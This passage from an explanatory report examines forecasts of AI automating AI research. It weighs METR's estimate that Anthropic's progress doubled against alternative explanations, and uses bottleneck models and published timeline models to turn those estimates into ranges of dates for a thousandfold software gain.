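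METR's published reasoning doesn't rule this out. It excludes faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments use a separate share of the chips. METR also expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the coming year. Tadepalli agrees, but because he thinks Anthropic can use more of it. One researcher told METR that their work was now limited by ideas and compute, no longer by code, which fits Tadepalli's account.

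However, his explanation requires a very large change in how Anthropic uses its chips. Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year. If research compute used to grow at that rate too, it would have had to grow about 7.5-fold over the period to reach 2.5 times its previous trend. If the company's total compute still only tripled, researchers' share of the chips would have had to rise from, for example, 20% to 50%. METR's staff studied Anthropic's data on computing power and would probably have noticed such a shift, but the published assessment gives no figure for it.

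Tadepalli concedes that his assumption of a constant price is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each additional chip costs more. If this cost rises 2.5-fold every time research compute doubles, the company adds much less compute, and AI accounts for about 80% of the joint gain instead of 55%. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic was slow to move its chips, because he would be "shocked" if leading AI companies did not think about this constantly.

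How to divide the credit also depends on the question being asked. If Anthropic used more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole gain, and METR's 80% could be right. But a forecast of a software intelligence explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli's lower figure is the relevant one if he is right about what happened.

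### A late gain from reasoning models

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. That would explain Anthropic's recent speedup without faster researchers or more chips. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but began to improve roughly twice as fast in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry's best models didn't start improving four times as fast.

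This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since some of them had already sped up in the earlier period. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. But METR's 80% refers to the current acceleration, and a new training method should eventually run into harder problems unless some other factor keeps progress going. METR thinks that factor is mostly AI. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't judge how well they answer nostalgebraist's argument.

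If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling was a one-time jump. In that case, the duration ratio (*s*) was 1 before it and is 1 again now, so the doubling doesn't support the halving forecast.

### What the doubling reveals about the feedback loop

Based on METR's assessment, Davidson now expects full automation much sooner, because AI already speeds up research more than he had expected and is improving faster. After looking at each of the three links in the feedback loop, he also raised his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating after full automation, but by a smaller amount.

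He has changed his mind most about the link from capabilities to labour. While index scores rose by about as much as they previously had in two years, AI seems to have added far more labour than he expected from such a rise. He has also become slightly more optimistic about the link from research effort to capabilities, because some recent progress seems to have come from AI being easier to improve than he had thought.

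A shortage of computing power could block the link from labour to research effort. On 12 November, Davidson thought the doubled pace ruled out the strong bottleneck views. Six days later, he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme one, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. The views he finds more plausible put the limit at several times today's pace, and Anthropic hasn't tested them yet.

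The CES formula shows why not. The table assumes equal weights on labour and compute, experiment compute that stays on its previous path, and ideas that get no harder to find. The table's last column repeats the invented company's dates from the earlier comparison of elasticities.

| σ | Labour for algorithms to improve 2.5× as fast | Labour for 5× as fast | Invented company's ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
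| 0 | impossible | impossible | 120 months |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible | 72 months |
| 0.71 | 11× | about 1,700× | 52 months |
| 0.83 | 8× | 54× | 45 months |
| 1 | 6× | 25× | 40 months |

If extra labour alone made Anthropic's algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, σ must be above 0.5, which rules out the two latest dates. The other three rows all fit the measurement, because they require labour speed-ups of 6 to 11 times and nobody knows the true speed-up precisely enough to choose between them. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would take four times as much labour at σ = 1, but about 160 times as much at σ = 0.71. At 0.71, progress would therefore soon be close to its limit, even though there had been no sign of a bottleneck.

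Even the case against the top two rows depends on Tadepalli being wrong. If labour and experiment compute both rose 2.5-fold above their old paths, research would go 2.5 times as fast at any value of σ, including 0. The row for 0.5 also remains possible if the true pace is at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace. Algorithms would then improve less than 1.5 times as fast as before, well below that row's limit of 2.

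Davidson adds that the doubling doesn't test how much progress relies on algorithms that work only at ever larger scales, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout. He thinks METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks counts a little against this worry, but METR isn't confident in that finding. He concludes that the evidence points towards accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

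He also points out that if Anthropic progressed twice as fast without much more labour, someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of how much progress each unit of research effort produces. This doesn't follow if other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute, also grew much faster. Tadepalli's explanation relies on such growth, so he can accept METR's doubled pace without becoming much more confident in a software explosion.

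### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published six weeks before METR's assessment, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in detail against an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder and takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. He also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration.

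METR's data count against that last claim, at least for Anthropic. Naam relied on what companies had made public, and the clearest evidence of acceleration comes from internal models. But a faster pace doesn't by itself refute his argument about the strength of the loop, since a company can progress twice as fast with AI helping its researchers and still slow down as soon as it stops adding people and chips.

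Cotra's figures allow a rough check on the loop. If algorithms used to improve threefold a year and have improved 2.5 times as fast since October 2025, they gained about 16-fold in that year, or four doublings. If AI did not speed up research labour at the start of the year but sped it up tenfold by the end, and labour and compute have equal weights, research effort rose by the square root of ten, about 3.2-fold, or 1.7 doublings. That is about 0.4 doublings of effort for each doubling of the algorithms. If the returns to research (r) are 1, the loop needs a full doubling of effort per algorithmic doubling to sustain itself without more people or chips, about 2.4 times the actual increase. If r is 2, it needs half a doubling, only about 1.2 times the actual increase.

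This gap is much smaller than Naam's 5 to 10, and close to the one Cunningham and colleagues found from engineers' reports. But this estimate is probably too low. AI already helped somewhat in October 2025, so it added less than a tenfold speed-up during the year. Larger training runs also made the models more capable, but the calculation treats all of the extra labour as the result of better algorithms. If the labour speed-up was fivefold instead of tenfold, with the same progress in algorithms, the loop was about 3.4 times too weak at an r of 1. Naam may therefore be right that the loop could not yet sustain itself in 2026, even though he was wrong that progress had not accelerated. He says that he could be wrong and that the debate needs better data.

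## Combining the limits into a range of dates

Under the halving forecast, the invented company reaches a thousandfold gain in month 24, and every limit examined so far moves that date. The table compares the results. In every row, the first doubling takes 12 months and the stock of chips is fixed.

| What holds the company back | Setting | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the halving forecast) | s = 0.5 | 24 |
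| Work that stays at human speed | a tenth of the work | 34 |
| Scarce experiment compute, no ceiling | labour exponent 0.55 | 37 |
| Minimum cycle time | three months | 42 |
| Scarce experiment compute, with a ceiling | σ = 0.71, equal weights | 52 |
| Cap on how much research can run in parallel | cap rises as A^0.3 | 56 |
| Ideas get harder to find | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 90 |
| Extra labour adds nothing | σ = 0 | 120 |
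| Ideas get harder faster than labour grows | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 | 167 |

The longest time is seven times the shortest. A forecaster can't just pick the row for the limit she finds most convincing, because a real company would face several limits at once. She can't add up the delays either, because they overlap. A slow approval meeting adds no delay if everyone is already waiting for a training run. A leading AI company would also almost certainly keep buying chips.

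### Several limits at once

Suppose the company has Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute (C), loses nothing to duplicated work (λ = 1), and finds that ideas get moderately harder (β = 0.3). Research labour rises in step with the software level (A), so the pace of software progress relative to month 0 is

A^0.55 × C^0.45 × A^(−0.3) = A^0.25 × C^0.45.

With experiment compute (C) fixed, each doubling makes research about 1.19 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.84 times as long as the one before, and ten take about 62 months. If experiment compute doubles every year, ten doublings take about 39 months. That growth rate is cautious, since Kwa estimates that experiment compute currently grows by a factor of 2.6 to 3 a year.

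A minimum cycle time of three months, with at most one doubling per cycle, adds only about two weeks if compute is fixed, because the tenth doubling is the only one that would otherwise take less than three months. If compute grows, the minimum adds more than seven months, bringing the total to 46 months.

| Doubling | Length with fixed compute | Length with compute doubling yearly | The same, with a three-month minimum |
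|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3rd | 8.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 5th | 6.0 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 7th | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 10th | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3 |
| All ten | 62 | 39 | 46 |

The binding constraint therefore changes at month 28. Until then, the company's pace depends on its labour, its chips and the difficulty of the remaining ideas. After that, it depends on how quickly the company can train and check a new model, and extra chips help only if they shorten that process. Burtsev also finds, more generally, that once a company does enough research, the length of its development cycle limits how fast gains can build on each other. In his model, growing difficulty can later end the self-amplifying period.

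The estimates so far assume that the new chips go only to experiments. If the chips also ran more AI researchers, the ten doublings would take about 28 months without the minimum, a saving of more than ten months, and about 41 months with it, a saving of only five.

Delays from human work overlap in the same way. Leaving a tenth of the work at human speed adds ten months to the halving forecast but less than three to the 46-month case, because the company was already waiting for its cycles to finish.

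How quickly ideas get harder to find is still very uncertain, so the next table varies β and the minimum cycle time together.

| β | Fixed compute, no minimum | Compute doubles yearly, no minimum | With a one-month minimum | With a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 28 | 30 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 62 | 39 | 39 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 141 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

In the bottom row, when compute is fixed, each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no software intelligence explosion. If compute grows, the company still reaches its target in about five years. The rows differ by more than eight years when compute is fixed, but by about a year and a half when it grows and the minimum is three months.

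All these dates depend heavily on the length of the first doubling, which the example assumes is 12 months. Chan and colleagues start from 4.5 months. With that figure, a β of 0.3 and growing compute, the company would need about 19 months without a minimum cycle and 32 months with a three-month minimum, which would limit the pace of progress from month 8.

### One date, three predictions

Predicting the date of a thousandfold gain requires predicting both when full automation will arrive and how fast progress will be afterwards. Suppose one forecaster expects full automation in December 2027 and then allows the 46 months of the combined case. Another expects it in October 2029 and accepts the halving forecast. Both predict a thousandfold gain by October 2031, but they expect very different progress before then. In the second forecast, more than half of the doublings come in the last six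 weeks, which would leave very little time to react.

A third prediction is how far software can improve before progress levels off. This limit hardly affects a forecast of a thousandfold gain if software can improve a trillionfold, but the gain will never happen if the returns to research run out after a hundredfold improvement.

Each prediction depends on different inputs. The date of full automation depends mostly on how quickly more capable models take over research tasks. The pace afterwards depends on how much labour automation adds, how far that labour can replace experiment compute, the gap between λ and β, and the minimum cycle time. The end point depends on how far today's software is from its limits. Tadepalli's two measures of AI progress divide roughly the same way, with capability gains bringing full automation closer and efficiency gains determining how much research a given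 stock of chips can do afterwards.

### Models of when automation arrives

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) describes Thomas Kwa's deliberately simple model, which has eight parameters. If AI can do a share *f* of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so human labour counts for 1/(1 − f) times as much. That means it counts twice as much when AI can do half the tasks, and 100 times as much when AI can do 99%. This is Amdahl's law, assuming AI does its share instantly. The model then combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function and assumes that ideas get harder to find.

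The share of tasks that AI can do, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve as chips and algorithms improve, approaching 100% without reaching it. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026. Raising *f* from 50% to 73% requires efficiency to rise between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. He also assumed that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times the research output, even though people still do some of the work.

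Changing β, or how much efficiency has to rise before AI takes over the next tasks, moves Kwa's date far more than changing the other inputs. The weight of labour relative to compute has little effect because both grow quickly. The same is true of the invented company if its compute doubles every year. With β at 0.3, lowering the labour exponent from 0.55 to Ho and Whitfill's one-third then delays the target only from month 39 to month 45. With fixed compute, the same change delays it from month 62 to month 108. The dispute over labour's weight therefore matters much more for an explosion on fixed chips than for a company that keeps expanding.

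The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is more detailed and divides AI progress into three stages. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the first stage, the model extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can replace a company's whole coding staff, adjusting for help from AI and for slower growth in chips and hiring. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The third stage runs from full automation towards superintelligence. Running the model thousands of times with different inputs gives a range of dates.

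Adding limits to this model changed its dates substantially. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the older *AI 2027* model to December 2031 in the new one. Updated inputs account for about one of the five years. About two come from AI helping less before coding is fully automated, partly because the older model omitted the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Slower growth in compute and staff adds another year, and so does including experiment compute, which the older model also omitted.

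Lifland then adjusted the result by judgement, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of data. This moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of automated coding and a 60% chance within three.

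The shape of the time-horizon trend has an even larger effect than the added limits. Kwa notes that one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters have to guess this parameter from a short data series, so even a very detailed model can produce a date that depends heavily on one uncertain number.

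### Models of how fast and how far

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts at full automation and keeps compute fixed. It defines full automation as 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each as capable as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. A Cobb-Douglas function combines labour and experiment compute. The simulations vary the following inputs.

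| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, including labour's weight | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of doubling labour (exponent on pace) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into one year. In about 20%, more than ten years do. The chance that three years of progress fit into four months is about 40%. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress.

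The initial speed-up scales the whole timetable, so doubling it halves the time until each date. Its size is mostly a matter of opinion. Five researchers' estimates of the total effect were equivalent to software progress going about ten times as fast, but their separate estimates for each source of speed-up combined to give 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

The starting speed explains most of the difference between their results and the invented company's. They assume that software recently doubled every three months, so at eight times that pace the first doubling takes about 11 days. With their median inputs, ten doublings take between three and four months. If the first doubling took 12 months instead, ten doublings would take about nine years with the same returns. Their measure counts better models as well as cheaper ones, so a doubling means somewhat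 more than in the example. Even so, two forecasters could agree on every exponent and still differ by years because they assume different starting speeds.

Their median of 1.2 for the returns to research comes from a chain of adjustments like Eth and Davidson's. The estimate starts at 1.4 for image recognition, rises to about 4 to account for gains in capability and later refinements, and falls to 3 and then 1.7 because the hardware is fixed. It finally drops to 1.2 because returns should worsen before full automation arrives. Each step is reasonable, but the result is so close to 1 that a slightly different judgement at any step would change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

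The returns also fall steadily as software approaches its limits, and reach zero there. If they start at 1.2, they drop below 1 after a sixth of the distance, which is about a 70-fold gain in training efficiency at the median distance, and progress slows from then on. If they start at 3.6, they stay above 1 for more than 70% of the way. The distance to the limits, the least certain input, therefore affects how long progress accelerates as well as where it stops.

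Forethought's simulations assume that nobody pauses to check the AI's work or to assess legal risks. Two variants, one that allows time for retraining and one in which AI gradually takes over the work before full automation, support the same broad conclusion that AI is likely to make more than three years of progress in one year, but unlikely to make more than ten. The simulations also hold compute fixed, so they underestimate the speed of progress at a company that keeps buying chips. However, an acceleration before full automation could use up some of the easy gains, leaving fewer for afterward.

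Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop the assumption of fixed hardware. In their economic model, advances in one research sector make research in others more productive. Better software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

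A loop that is too weak alone can therefore succeed in combination. Suppose each doubling of software led to 0.8 of another doubling through software research. The effect would die out after a few rounds. If the same doubling also led to better chips, and these contributed another 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and each round would be larger than the last. (These numbers are invented.)

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Six years is much slower than the halving forecast, but the result suggests that growth could still accelerate beyond ordinary rates if a software explosion failed. However, the hardware feedback loop is slow because chip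 factories take years to build.

The review that Chan and colleagues published in September 2026 is more cautious about combining limits. Its best-known figure, progress at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half, assumes returns of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottleneck. At that speed, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks, far less time than a top model's training run. Chan and colleagues discuss compute, data, slow tasks and long training runs one by one and find that the evidence on each doesn't rule out an explosion, but they don't calculate what happens when several of these limits apply together. Davidson and his co-author Anton Korinek also co-wrote the review, so its agreement with the other two models is not independent support.

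### The latest update

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since December 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at twofold and guessed that full automation corresponds to 20-fold. He expected the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would then take about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. It would take 15 months if the gain doubled every three and a half months, as staff surveys at Anthropic suggested.

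*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also added the time needed to retrain models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead went further and, in a quarter of his simulations, set a six-month minimum for the whole path from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, to allow for sequential steps that the model leaves out. The three-month minimum in the running example is the same kind of correction, but it doesn't cover the whole path.

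After METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which is close to full automation, in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

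| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste, continued at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of AI's help, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | late 2027 |
| Rising speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software progress runs away | some time in 2027 |
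| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods use the same few measurements from one company. The last row also depends on the few, very unusual simulation runs that match METR's figure. If the model's structure is wrong, those runs may match for the wrong reasons. For example, if extra experiment compute caused much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, AI's own contribution was smaller than 1.7 and the February date is too early. Lifland and colleagues get a later date when they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, and they could not settle why the model had failed. Still, continuing the recent pace gives 2027, so the forecast of early automation doesn't require further acceleration.

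### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few people forecast the acceleration itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would triple the pace. Effective compute counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. The median expert gave a probability of 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

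The participants also considered a scenario in which AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability that the pace would triple rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. Both groups still thought tripling was unlikely. With only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude on other questions, these medians are not robust.

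This forecast could still prove right or wrong. METR's later estimate is of a doubling at one company, relative to a period that began in March 2024. Other forecasts have already proved too low. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of that range is the lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

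In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that most groups had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still expected AI to reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

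Shorter forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median prediction for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median prediction was 20 percentage points too low.

The most aggressive forecasts, by contrast, were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd found that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

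Cautious forecasters therefore have good reason to question their habits. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The AI Futures Project added real limits to its forecast in 2025, but these didn't make up for starting from too slow a pace, and within a year the five-year delay they helped produce looked far too long.

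Many of the misses have the same cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Anyone who expected the 2024 trend to fade would have been wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue together. The misses also provide little evidence about bottlenecks that become important only later. In the combined example with growing compute, a company with a three-month minimum cycle and one with no minimum have exactly the same record until month 28. A forecaster who ignored the minimum could be right for more than two years and still predict the target seven months too early. Fast progress while people still did much of the research also can't show how well a thousand times as much AI labour would make up for scarce experiments.

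### How to state the forecast

Readers can't tell from a single date which of these assumptions the forecaster is making. A better forecast for the invented company is that the thousandfold gain will come 30 to 62 months after full automation, with 46 months as the central case. This forecast uses Greenblatt's exponents and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that experiment compute doubles every year. The range covers β from 0 to 0.6 and a minimum cycle time of one to three months.

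That range is still too narrow for a real company because it leaves out uncertainty about the first doubling and the chip supply. If compute stopped growing in month 0, the late end would move from 62 months to 141. People are also poor at judging how wide their ranges should be. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked for ranges that would contain the answer 90% of the time. On his example question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

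The forecaster should also state which constraint is binding and what conditions the forecast assumes. In the central case, research effort sets the pace until month 28 and the cycle time sets it afterwards. A forecast for a real company should state what it assumes about policy. The dates the AI Futures Project has published since August 2026 assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not show that its model was wrong.

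Finally, she should say in advance what would change her forecast. If the company learns to train and check a new top model in one month, the central date moves from month 46 to month 39. The third doubling would end in month 22 if ideas got no harder to find, in month 25 in the central case and in month 29 with β at 0.6, so its timing gives evidence about β. If it ends in month 29 even though compute has grown as expected, she should move her central date towards month 62.
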